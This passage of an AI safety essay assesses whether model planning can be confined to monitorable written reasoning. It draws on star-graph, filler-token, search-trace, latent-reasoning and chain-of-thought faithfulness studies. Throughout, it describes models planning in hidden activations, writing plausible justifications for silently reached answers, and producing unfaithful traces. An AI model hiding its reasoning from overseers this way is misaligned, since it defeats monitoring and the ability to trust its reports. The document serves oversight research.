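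The number of layers alone is therefore not enough to support Premise 1. For problems that a model can represent as a small fixed map, the number of steps it can plan without writing depends mainly on what it learns in training.

### Training at a single depth

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested whether models could discover a planning method without easier problems to build on. They trained each copy of a model on star graphs of a single depth and graded only the first point of its answer. This prevents the Clever Hans cheat, since there is no later path to copy, but it also gives a model useful feedback only when it carries out every step correctly.

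The graphs had two, three, four, five or ten branches. Since a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer branches, Xu and colleagues converted accuracy into a skill score. For a graph with $k$ branches,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model passes at a given depth if, for at least one number of branches, it beats guessing by a margin that luck would produce less than once in 100,000 tests. A model's discovery ceiling is the greatest depth at which it passes after training.

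| Model | Training graphs per setting | Discovery ceiling | Numbers of branches solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 steps | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 steps | All |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 steps | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 steps | All |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 steps | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 steps | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

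The small transformer started from random weights, while the others were language models already trained on text. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders train GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues gave it three solved examples in the prompt. They also turned off its written reasoning. It passed at seven steps and failed at eight. Without the examples, it reached five steps.

Trained models nearly always scored close to either 1 or 0, because they learned in two stages. They first learned to name any point next to the source, which is no better than guessing. They then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs, which didn't help with new ones. With ten branches, the small transformer didn't complete the first stage. The language models always completed it, so size helped with breadth more than with depth.

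Giving the small transformer 16 or 32 layers instead of eight did not enable it to plan four steps. This fits the theory that the difficulty is finding the right weights rather than a shortage of layers. Where the transformer succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the correct branch. In the graphs with four and five branches that Xu and colleagues drew, attention began at the target in the early layers and moved towards the source in later ones. It looks like the model works backwards one step at a time, which is slower than the merging that Saparov and colleagues found, but Xu and colleagues did not edit the activations to confirm this.

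More training runs or more data might raise these ceilings. Qwen3-32B solved five-step graphs almost perfectly with four or five branches but did no better than guessing with two or three. Fewer branches shouldn't make the problem harder, so some of these failures were probably bad luck in training. GPT-4o also had only 100 training graphs for each setting. Xu and colleagues accept that more data might help, but think it unlikely because models fail so abruptly and more data did not help the open models.

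They conclude that scale does little to increase planning depth, partly because GPT-5.4 reached only two steps further than GPT-4o. But that compares a trained GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 given only three examples. When both were given only the three examples, GPT-4o reached four steps and GPT-5.4 reached seven. GPT-5.4 also did better at six steps (an average skill of 0.63) than GPT-4o did at four (0.44). The two versions date from August 2024 and March 2026, 19 months apart.

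A model can also make some progress without meeting the strict threshold. Without examples, GPT-5.4 solved 25 of 100 six-step graphs with ten branches, when it needed 26 to pass and guessing would solve about ten.

### Discovering a method and carrying it out

A model with a discovery ceiling of five steps may still be able to carry out six or more. Xu and colleagues trained each model only on the deepest graphs it could learn to solve, then tested it on deeper ones. After training on five-step graphs, Qwen3-32B still beat guessing at eight steps, but the same base model learned nothing useful when trained directly on six-step graphs. The paper's summary gives eight steps as the limit, although the main text says that GPT-4o reached four steps beyond its training depth, which would make nine.

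Accuracy fell as the graphs got deeper. When models made mistakes, they often picked a point on the correct branch but too far from the source, such as 8 instead of 3 in the example. This error accounted for 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes, which suggests that the model traced the branch back from the target but ran out of steps before reaching the answer.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the models to write out every point from the target back to the answer, so for the example they would write "2, 8, 3". The language models learned this within about 20 training updates and solved 20-step graphs almost perfectly. The small transformer also solved 20-step graphs, except those with ten branches.

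The models did much better than those that planned without writing, but this experiment changed two things at once. The models had room to write down each step, and training also showed them what each step should be. Some of the improvement may come from being shown the steps rather than from writing them down. Xu and colleagues found some evidence for this when they gradually removed the written steps and the small transformer could then solve two-branch, six-step graphs in its activations.

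Discovering a method can be much harder than executing it. Suppose a method has five parts, and each attempt has a one in ten chance of producing any given part. If the model is rewarded only when all five are in place, it needs about 100,000 attempts on average. If easier problems reward each part as it appears, it needs about ten attempts per part, or 50 in total. Training doesn't make random attempts, but mixed-difficulty training has a similar advantage, because a model that has learned three steps needs only one more repetition of the same computation to learn four.

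Whether premise 1 holds in practice thus depends on which experiment ordinary training resembles. Internet text mixes easy and hard problems, which favours the optimistic result of Saparov and colleagues. But their random graphs also mixed the two, and the hard ones were too rare for the model to learn from. Natural text may have the same imbalance, particularly since writers tend to spell out the steps of a difficult problem. Developers who generate their own training problems can easily correct this by including equal numbers of problems at every depth. They might do so only to get better answers from a model that writes less, without intending to teach it to plan without writing.

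### Minutes instead of steps

Few real tasks have a known number of steps. *Think Fast* (2026), by Gould, Ward and colleagues, measures how much models can do without writing on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, coding, puzzles and strategic reasoning. It puts these questions on one scale by estimating how long each would take a person. A model's no-scratchpad time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time without written reasoning.

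For GPT-5.5, this horizon is just over three minutes. Gould and colleagues find that the horizon of the leading models has doubled about once a year for six years, which implies that it started at about three seconds. They also measured the tasks by how much reasoning o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, needs to write to solve them. GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on tasks for which o3-mini needs at least 1,500 tokens, or about two pages. An overseer could have read that reasoning if GPT-5.5 had needed to write it.

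Gould and colleagues' median projections are that the horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Going from seven minutes to 25 in two years requires a doubling about every 13 months. Doubling every nine months would instead bring the horizon to about 44 minutes in 2030, and doubling every 18 months would bring it to about 18 minutes. Gould and colleagues stress that the projections are very uncertain. There is no particular reason for the trend to continue if developers change how they design or train models. A change that lets models carry more information between passes could speed it up, while training that relies more on written reasoning could slow it down.

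GPT-5.5's three-minute horizon doesn't mean that it can plan for three minutes, because many of the questions require knowledge, calculation or insight rather than a sequence of future actions. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, and a model that succeeds at a hidden task half the time is not yet reliable at it. But 50% may be enough for a harmful plan that fails safely and can be tried again.

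### Extra room without extra words

A model can also do better without writing anything meaningful. Researchers add filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about the solution, but the model computes activations for each filler token and can use them when it answers.

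*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that more recent models do benefit from filler, although nobody had trained them to use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports his finding that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) notes that he also found that repeating the question can help in the same way.

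Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. None of the models could write out its working. The results for some of them, with and without counting from 1 to 100, were:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
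| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

The benefit varies between models and tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler themselves through its interface. They warn that this may have affected which answers entered the sample, and their summary gives a maximum gain of only 13 points. The same warning applies to GPT-5.5, which hardly needed filler for either task. The gains are also small compared with those from written reasoning. Extra computation doesn't fully explain them, because in some tests filler helped even when the model couldn't use it to process the question.

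Brauer and colleagues give better evidence that models sometimes use filler to work on the problem. One of their puzzles sets a variable to 51, defines another as twice the first minus 21, and asks for three times the second minus 79. Solving it takes four calculations in a row, giving 102, 81, 243 and 164. With filler, accuracy on such puzzles rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, another open model.

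The researchers could read the intermediate numbers from the activations at the filler tokens. To test whether the model used them, they copied those activations from one puzzle into another with the same arithmetic but different numbers. The model's answer changed 35% of the time but matched the first puzzle's answer only 6% of the time. The model evidently uses the filler activations but also relies on information elsewhere.

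Filler doesn't remove the limit on sequential computation. A filler dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so unlike a written "81", it carries no result back to the bottom layer. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate numbers appeared in the same order through the layers with and without filler, but were spread over more positions with it. With filler, the model seems to use its layers better, with more room to hold several values at once.

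A long scratchpad therefore isn't necessarily informative to an overseer. When told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 produced its own filler in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, writing 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the puzzles from 29% to 46%. Brauer and colleagues' decoding method still recovered between 82% and 94% of the hidden values from the activations alone, with a language model interpreting the results. These were simple tasks with clear intermediate values, and a plan might be much harder to recognise.

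### A low ceiling and a rising horizon

A minute of human work doesn't correspond to any fixed number of steps, so models can solve problems that take people three minutes yet struggle to trace six connections on a list. Multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper takes a person many small operations, but GPT-5.5 almost always gets the answer without writing any of them, perhaps because training has taught it to combine several into one.

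A simple formula shows how this could raise the horizon while the number of steps stays the same. If a model can perform $d$ steps in a row and each replaces $c$ minutes of human work, its horizon is roughly

$$T = d \times c.$$

| Steps in a row | Human time replaced by each step | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 5 | 36 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |

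The last row would be surprising, because a model limited to five steps could reach a 25-minute horizon only if each step did what takes a person five minutes. That could happen in a familiar field, much as an experienced doctor recognises at a glance a disease that a student would take a long time to diagnose. Across many kinds of task, it seems more likely that the number of steps would also have to grow.

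Parallel work also widens the gap. A person adds up the cost of 20 purchases one at a time, while a transformer can read all 20 at once and combine them over a few layers. The task might take a person two minutes even though few of its steps must happen in sequence. Xu and colleagues found that larger models handle more branches better, which suggests that scale helps especially with this kind of breadth.

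Star graphs are unusual because they contain no partial clues. Most real problems contain hints that make one approach look more promising than another, and many resemble problems people have written about. A model can use those hints to skip some of the steps, which raises its score on a broad set of questions but not on star graphs. Some of the increase in the time horizon may therefore come from better heuristics rather than deeper planning.

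The star-graph results are more direct evidence for premise 1 than the time horizon is, because they count dependent steps. They support the premise for the models that Xu and colleagues tested, at least on problems without familiar patterns. They do not establish a permanent limit, because small transformers can learn much longer look-ahead from a suitable mixture of problems, and GPT-5.4 already reaches further than GPT-4o under the same conditions. The time horizon is weaker evidence about the number of steps, but it better indicates what a model could accomplish with them. If the time horizon keeps doubling, premise 4, that short plans are harmless, could become false even if premise 1 remains true.

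A model might have most of what it needs to plan more steps without writing and lack only the right practice, so testing each new model on star graphs straight after its normal training would not give developers enough warning. Developers could also train a copy of the model on graphs of mixed depths, then test how many steps it can plan on graphs and on tasks where its actions change the situation. A large improvement after a little training would mean that the model's plans were short because of what it had practised, and that more training could lengthen them without the model writing any more in its scratchpad.

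## Training methods that move planning into or out of text

If practice can lengthen the plans a model makes in its activations, developers need to consider which planning their training teaches it to do there. Premise 2 of the confinement argument is that training can make a model do its longer planning in text. The most direct way to try this is to train the model on examples of written planning.

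### Writing a search out

In 2024, two groups trained small transformers to write out whole searches, including the wrong turns. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines some numbers by ordinary arithmetic, using each number once, to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example in this format, where the task is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. In simplified form, the search runs:

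| Operation | Numbers left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 = 10 | 3, 10 | Continue, because the 3 is unused |
| 3 + 10 = 13 | 13 | Miss |
| 10 − 3 = 7 | 7 | Miss, return to the start |
| 2 × 3 = 6 | 5, 6 | Continue |
| 5 + 6 = 11 | 11 | Miss |
| 6 − 5 = 1 | 1 | Miss, return to the start |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 5, 5 | Continue |
| 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 | Solved |

Training only on solutions would use just the last two rows. Gandhi and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 searches and another on 500,000 solutions, all for problems with four starting numbers. The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on solutions, even though only 57% of the training searches had found an answer.

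These written searches record only part of the planning. Gandhi and colleagues chose to include the states the search visits and the points where it turns back, but not its estimates of how promising each state is or its reasons for discarding some. An overseer can therefore see which options the model tried, but not how it ranked them. In the example, nothing explains why the search begins with 2 × 5.

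*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) used a format that does include the ranking. It trained transformers on records of searches by A\*, an algorithm that repeatedly extends the route with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. In a maze, the line "create 1 1 c2 c1" means that the square at column 1, row 1 joins the list of candidates, that reaching it takes two steps, and that the goal is an estimated one step further. On more than 90% of new mazes, the models wrote such a record, thousands of tokens long, without an error.

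Training on written search traces also helped on Sokoban. Among models with 45 million parameters, the one trained on A\* traces found the shortest solution to 90.8% of 200 new puzzles, compared with 86.8% for the one trained only on solutions. A solution-only model with 757 million parameters reached 92.2%, so a larger network could make up for the lack of traces. In mazes, the traces helped most when there were few training examples.

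The main drawback of written search traces is their length. Gandhi and colleagues used only four starting numbers because a search with five can take 60,000 tokens, and Lehnert and colleagues warn that an A\* trace may grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Later work has looked for ways to direct the search. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) gives a Stream of Search model part of a correct solution as a hint. The model can continue from the hint, and longer hints help more. But the model would have been unlikely to write the resulting text on its own, so training directly on that text might damage its ability to search.

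### Shortening the record

Lehnert and colleagues also trained their Sokoban model to search less. They had it write 32 attempts at each training puzzle and kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, if it was shorter than the original trace. They trained the model further on these shorter traces and repeated the process twice. The final model, called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of puzzles optimally, with traces that averaged 26.8% shorter than those of A\*. According to Lehnert and colleagues, the model no longer imitated A\* by then.

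The traces may have become shorter because Searchformer learned to search more efficiently, for instance by recognising unpromising positions at once. Or it may have moved part of the search into its activations, following some branches to dead ends without writing them down. Both would produce the same trace, and the selection rule can't distinguish them because it checks only the length of the text and the final plan. The same ambiguity applies to Gandhi and colleagues' model, which visited fewer states after further training while solving about 5 to 6% more problems.

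Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, checked the written searches themselves. They trained models with about 380 million parameters on A\* traces for 30 by 30 mazes, then wrote a program that replays each trace. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, expands a square that was never a candidate, or doesn't lead to the plan the model gives. One model trained on mazes without loops and another on mazes that could contain them. Both then had reinforcement learning that rewarded correct plans:

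| Training mazes | Stage | Correct plans | Correct plans with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Before | 79.9% | 97.1% |
| Without loops | After | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| With loops | Before | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| With loops | After | 89.1% | 43.4% |

In the second model, the share of mazes with a correct plan and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%, while the share with a correct plan and an invalid trace rose from about 11% to 50%. All of the net improvement therefore came from plans that the written search did not properly support. This didn't happen in the first model, and it is unclear why the two differed.

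A single illegal operation makes a trace of thousands of tokens fail the replay test, so an invalid trace may still show most of the search. But the traces were least reliable on mazes that needed longer searches than any in the model's training data, where an overseer would need them most. Valmeekam and colleagues found that only 52% to 62% of the model's correct plans for these mazes had valid traces, even without reinforcement learning.

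They also trained models on traces from different mazes, so the text before each answer had the right format but was unrelated to the problem. On mazes without loops, such a model found a correct route 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on matching traces and 10.0% for one trained without traces. The irrelevant text evidently helped without recording the search, probably by allowing the model more computation before it answered, as filler tokens do. A model can therefore learn to write out a search while doing its planning outside that text.

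This may happen more easily in mazes than in other planning problems, because the map is fixed and the checker accepted any legal route, not just the shortest. Repeating the experiment on Sokoban would show whether irrelevant traces still help when each action changes the board.

### Stopping a forward pass early

Another approach reduces the computation available for unwritten planning. After "walkie-", for example, a model needs little computation to predict "talkie", so it could use the remaining layers to prepare for later tokens. *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning* (Pavlova, Koroliuk et al., 2026) trains models to skip those layers.

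The method adds a small component called an exit head after every fifth layer. The exit head computes a probability of stopping from the activations, and the model stops with that probability. If it stops, the activations pass unchanged to the output. Later tokens can still attend to this position, but in the skipped layers they receive only the unchanged activations, so the model can't use those layers to do extra computation for later tokens.

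Training has two stages. In the first, called self-distillation, the original model teaches a copy of itself when it can stop. The researchers read off the prediction that the original would make at each possible exit and measure how far it differs from the final prediction. This difference, $D_k$, is zero if the two are identical. The target probability of stopping at exit $k$, once the model has reached it, is

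$$s_k = 2\,[1-\sigma(cD_k)],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $c$ sets how close the predictions must be. To leave at exit $k$, the model must also have passed all the earlier ones, so the overall probability is

$$p_k = s_k\prod_{j<k}(1-s_j).$$

With $c=1$ and invented differences for a network with three exits, the calculation gives:

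| Exit | Difference from final prediction | Chance of stopping if reached | Overall chance of leaving here |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 9% | 9% |
| Second | 2.0 | 24% | 22% |
| Third | 0.5 | 76% | 52% |
| Final layer | 0 | 100% | 17% |

The copy learns to match both the original's predictions and these exit probabilities. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it exited early on 47% of tokens. Most of those exits were in layers 20 to 25 of 28, so it skipped only 6.4% of layers on average. Setting $c$ to 0.25 raised the average to 22.4%, but GPT-5 rated the text's coherence at 1.1 out of 10, compared with 7.5 at $c=1$ and 8.9 for the original model.

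The second stage uses reinforcement learning to encourage earlier exits. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\bar{\ell} - \beta D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ rewards correct answers, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average layer at which the model exits, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its output has moved from the base model's. A larger $\lambda$ makes deep computation more expensive. Since the penalty depends on the average depth and not the total, the model can write more tokens without paying more. It can therefore replace a few deep passes with many shallow ones, which is what the method is meant to encourage.

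A model could also lower its average depth by padding its output with easy tokens. Suppose it writes 100 tokens using all its layers, then adds 100 easy tokens that each use 80% of them. Its average depth falls to 90%, but it still does all of its original computation. This doesn't seem to be the main effect in the experiment, where the model mostly learned to skip the last layer consistently, but a larger $\lambda$ could still encourage padding.

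Pavlova and colleagues tried the second stage on a model with 4 billion parameters, using questions about what the characters in a story believe. Over 380 training steps, the average share of layers used fell from 98% to about 95%, and to 90% in some runs. Accuracy rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%, though each test used only 60 questions. The early exits may not have contributed to the rise, because the training also rewarded correct answers and the researchers report no run without the depth penalty.

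They did not test whether the model planned less in its activations or whether its scratchpad became easier to monitor. Skipping one layer in 20 might change little. In Gemma-3 27B, the planned rhyme had reached the line break by about layer 30 of 62, so removing the last few layers would leave that plan in place. The last layers matter more in some networks, such as Leela, which loses about 600 rating points without its final layer. To find out how early exits affect planning, researchers would need to make the model skip many more layers on problems that require a plan.

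### Hiding the question

An ordinary language model can ignore its scratchpad and work out the answer from the question. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) prevent this by removing the question once the model has written a scratchpad of limited length, so the model has to answer from the scratchpad alone. They call this Markovian training because in a Markov process the future depends on the past only through the current state, which here is the scratchpad text.

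The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

$$R = \ln \pi(a\mid t) - \ln \pi'(a\mid t').$$

The trained model writes text $t$ and then assigns the correct answer $a$ a probability $\pi(a\mid t)$, while the frozen copy does the same with its own text $t'$. If the frozen copy gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and the trained model gives it 60%, the reward is $\ln(0.6/0.2) = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. Training also penalizes the model for writing very differently from the original model, which makes a private code less likely.

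Viteri and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and compared the results with the same training when the question stays visible:

| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
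| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Hiding the question reduces performance only slightly on most tasks, but substantially on general knowledge. The text also improved with training. Before training, the model listed all the numbers in an addition problem and guessed a total. Afterwards, it wrote a running total, which a reader can check line by line.

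To test how much the answers depended on the text, Viteri and colleagues deleted or scrambled parts of it. On average, this lowered accuracy by 8.9 percentage points more when the question was hidden than when the model could see it. Most of that difference is expected, because a model that can see the question can use it to recover from damaged text. Giving the text to other models provides better evidence that it contains ordinary reasoning. Even GPT-2, which is probably too weak to read a sophisticated code, predicted the answers better from the text as training improved it.

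However, the method only requires the text to be sufficient for predicting the answer, which is a weaker requirement than showing how the model reached it. A scratchpad containing only the correct answer would qualify. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification. They consider this unlikely, partly because their problems are too hard for the models to solve that way.

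Markovian training therefore relies on premise 1, that models can't plan far without writing. This may be true of an 8-billion-parameter model doing school mathematics, but it is less safe to assume of GPT-5.5, which has a no-scratchpad time horizon of three minutes. A strong enough model could satisfy the training by solving the problem silently, then writing the answer with a plausible explanation. Hiding the question would mainly affect plans too long to work out while reading it, so it could support weak but not strong confinement.

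### Removing the written steps

Developers also have reasons to move planning out of text, because generating each token takes time and money. In stepwise internalisation, a model first learns to solve problems with written steps. The trainer then removes some steps from the examples, trains the model until its accuracy recovers, and repeats this until little or no written working remains. In each round, the model only has to learn to do a small part of the working in its activations.

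Xu and colleagues' small transformer learned to solve six-step graphs in this way, although its discovery ceiling was three steps. Written planning can thus help train a model to plan without writing. Lehnert and colleagues' method of keeping the shortest successful traces is structured similarly and could unintentionally have the same effect.

Latent reasoning designs go further by giving the model a substitute for text. Coconut (Hao and colleagues) gradually replaces written steps with latent states, which are lists of numbers that the network produces and then takes back as input. Unlike filler tokens, latent states return results to the bottom layer, so they remove the limit that premise 1 relies on.

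A latent state can also hold far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys about 16 bits. A latent state of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 32,768 bits, though a network could reliably use only a fraction of that. In principle, the model could keep several possible continuations in one state, whereas writing a token would commit it to one.

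*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and Liu, 2026) presents PLaT, a design that separates reasoning from text. A planner produces a series of latent states, and a decoder can turn each one into words. To save time, the decoder normally produces just enough text to check whether the planner has reached an answer. The paper uses "planning" to mean working through mathematics problems, and it does not test whether the states represent future actions.

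The main gain is speed. With GPT-2 as the underlying model, written reasoning took 350 milliseconds per question, PLaT took 238 and Coconut took 101. CODI, which trains latent states to imitate a model that reasons in writing, took 240. But on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, written reasoning was much more accurate. These results are for a version of Llama with about a billion parameters:

| Method | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 128 attempts |
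|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 16.2% | 77.7% |
| CODI | 7.7% | 38.7% |
| Coconut | 5.2% | 27.6% |
| PLaT | 2.5% | 44.8% |

PLaT finds more correct answers than the other latent designs when it can make many attempts, but a user would still need a way to identify the correct one. If larger models show the same pattern, developers who want accuracy will have a good reason to keep their models' reasoning in text. For simple questions that a company answers millions of times a day, the saving from latent states could matter more.

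PLaT's decoder lets overseers request a text description of the planner's state at any time, but the planner never uses that text. When Wang and colleagues sampled ten descriptions of the same state, they got an average of 4.6 different ones, of which 4.3 were compatible with a reference solution. An overseer who read one of them would not know whether the model was following it. Wang and colleagues warn that the text may fail to describe the computation behind an answer.

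These experiments do not show whether the leading AI companies will adopt latent reasoning. They used small models, and companies usually publish few details of how their most capable systems work. A developer could support premise 2 by publicly committing not to pass latent states from one token to the next, particularly if outside auditors could inspect the architecture.

### What a demonstration would have to measure

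To show that a training method confines planning to text, researchers would need tasks with a known number of dependent steps, in which actions change the situation, such as Sokoban levels written as text. They could train two copies of a model with the same reward for correct answers, use the method on only one of them, and then test both without a scratchpad.

Suppose both copies can solve 20-step levels when they write, but the ordinary copy can plan ten steps without writing and the other only five. The method would then have moved some planning into text, because the second copy needs at least three written notes for a 20-step plan instead of one. If both could still plan ten steps without writing, the method would not have reduced unwritten planning, even if the scratchpads had become much longer.

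A model could also score low without a scratchpad merely because it had been trained out of answering directly. If brief training on levels of mixed difficulty restored the missing steps, the method would have changed only what the model tends to do.

Researchers would need to test the scratchpad separately, by checking whether an overseer who reads the first part of it can predict the model's later moves better than someone who sees only the level. The levels should have at least two equally good solutions, because otherwise the overseer could predict the moves without the text by solving the puzzle. Researchers could then change the written plan from one solution to another and see whether the model follows the new plan.

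A model that passed might still work out extra steps in its activations. Researchers could use probes like those used on the Sokoban networks to look for future moves that the text leaves out, then edit the activations to test whether those moves affect what the model does. Finding no such moves would support strong confinement, while finding only short plans would support weak confinement.

Developers would have a strong incentive to abandon the method if it needed three times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy, so the two copies should get the same amount of computation. Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because larger models can do more without writing, to see whether the difference between the copies persists or shrinks.

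## Whether the written plan is the one the model follows

Moving a model's planning into text helps an overseer only if the text shows the plan the model follows, which is premise 3 of the confinement argument. This premise combines the claims that the text influences what the model does, that it gives the model's real reasons, and that a reader can use it to predict the model's behaviour.

Suppose a language model plays a Sokoban level written as text. It writes in its scratchpad for a while, then pushes the left box first. Several things could have happened:

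| What the model did | Did the text cause the move? | Did it give the real reason? | Could a reader predict the move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out a plan in the scratchpad and followed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worked out a plan in its activations, then wrote it down accurately | No | Yes | Yes |
| Worked out a plan in a private code | Yes | Only to someone who knows the code | No |
| Took the order from a hint in the prompt, then made up a justification | No | No | Yes |

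In the last case, the reader predicts correctly but learns something false. On a level with no hint, the reader would expect the model to work out a good order by reasoning, but it might not.

Researchers usually call the first two properties faithfulness and the third monitorability. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithfulness in terms of two routes that information can take from the prompt to the answer, one through the scratchpad and one that bypasses it. When information bypasses the scratchpad, the scratchpad may look convincing without having contributed anything to the answer.

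### Cutting and editing the text

The standard tests for the shortcut come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 scratchpads for each question, averaging four sentences. They then cut each scratchpad off after every sentence and had the model answer from what remained. If $m(x)$ is the chance that the model gives its original answer after reading a fraction $x$ of the text, its reliance on the text is

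$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 [1-m(x)]\,dx,$$

the area over the curve. It is 0 if cutting the text never changes the answer, and higher if the answer depends on sentences near the end.

In a second test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. One question says that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the people own at least four. With the 24% changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%. The table shows the results for four of the eight sets:

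| Questions | AOC, text cut short | AOC, mistake added | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra problems, the scratchpad changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, and the model already answered most of those correctly without it. Larger models also relied less on the scratchpad on most tasks. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model uses its scratchpad more when it can't do the task without one. The logic questions are an odd case, since the scratchpad often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

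Two further tests checked for hidden uses of the scratchpad text. Rewording it made little difference, so the model was probably not storing information in its choice of words. Replacing it with dots did not help, though some newer models benefit from filler like this.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) used similar tests and found that models relied more on their written reasoning when they broke a question into smaller ones and answered those. Errors in the reasoning then changed their final answers much more often.

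These tests are harder to interpret for reasoning models, which learn to notice and correct their own errors. Such a model might read an inserted mistake, fix it and reach its original answer, which would look the same in the test as ignoring the text. A changed answer can also mislead, because an odd edit might confuse the model.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) addresses the second problem by comparing two kinds of edit. One changes an intermediate value, and a program computes what the final answer should become. The other is a placebo that preserves the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. The placebo is much like the random edits that Bush and colleagues used as a comparison in Sokoban.

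The same paper examines the bias that comes from scoring only the problems a model originally got right. In an invented example, a model solves 60 of 100 problems and follows the edit in 54 of those, but in only 10 of the 40 it got wrong. Scoring only the problems it solved gives 90%, while scoring all of them gives 64%. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) keeps only correct answers in order to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task, but an overseer also has to read the scratchpads behind wrong answers.

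### Whether the text gives the real reasons

A model's written reasoning can influence its answer and still omit other things that influenced it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that models sometimes take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that rationalises it.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests the two properties separately in three open reasoning models. The researchers inserted a hint into the models' reasoning and counted how often the responses still contained something they would normally include. They collected 45,000 responses to 50 questions. The inserted reasoning affected the responses, but the models did not acknowledge it. Because the reasoning was inserted, like the words injected into Claude's poems, this is weaker evidence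 about text that a model writes itself.

Another approach is to test whether a model's decisions depend on the reasons it states. If a model writes that it rejected a loan application because of low income, researchers can raise the income and see whether the decision changes. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes such a test and also proposes using it as a training objective.

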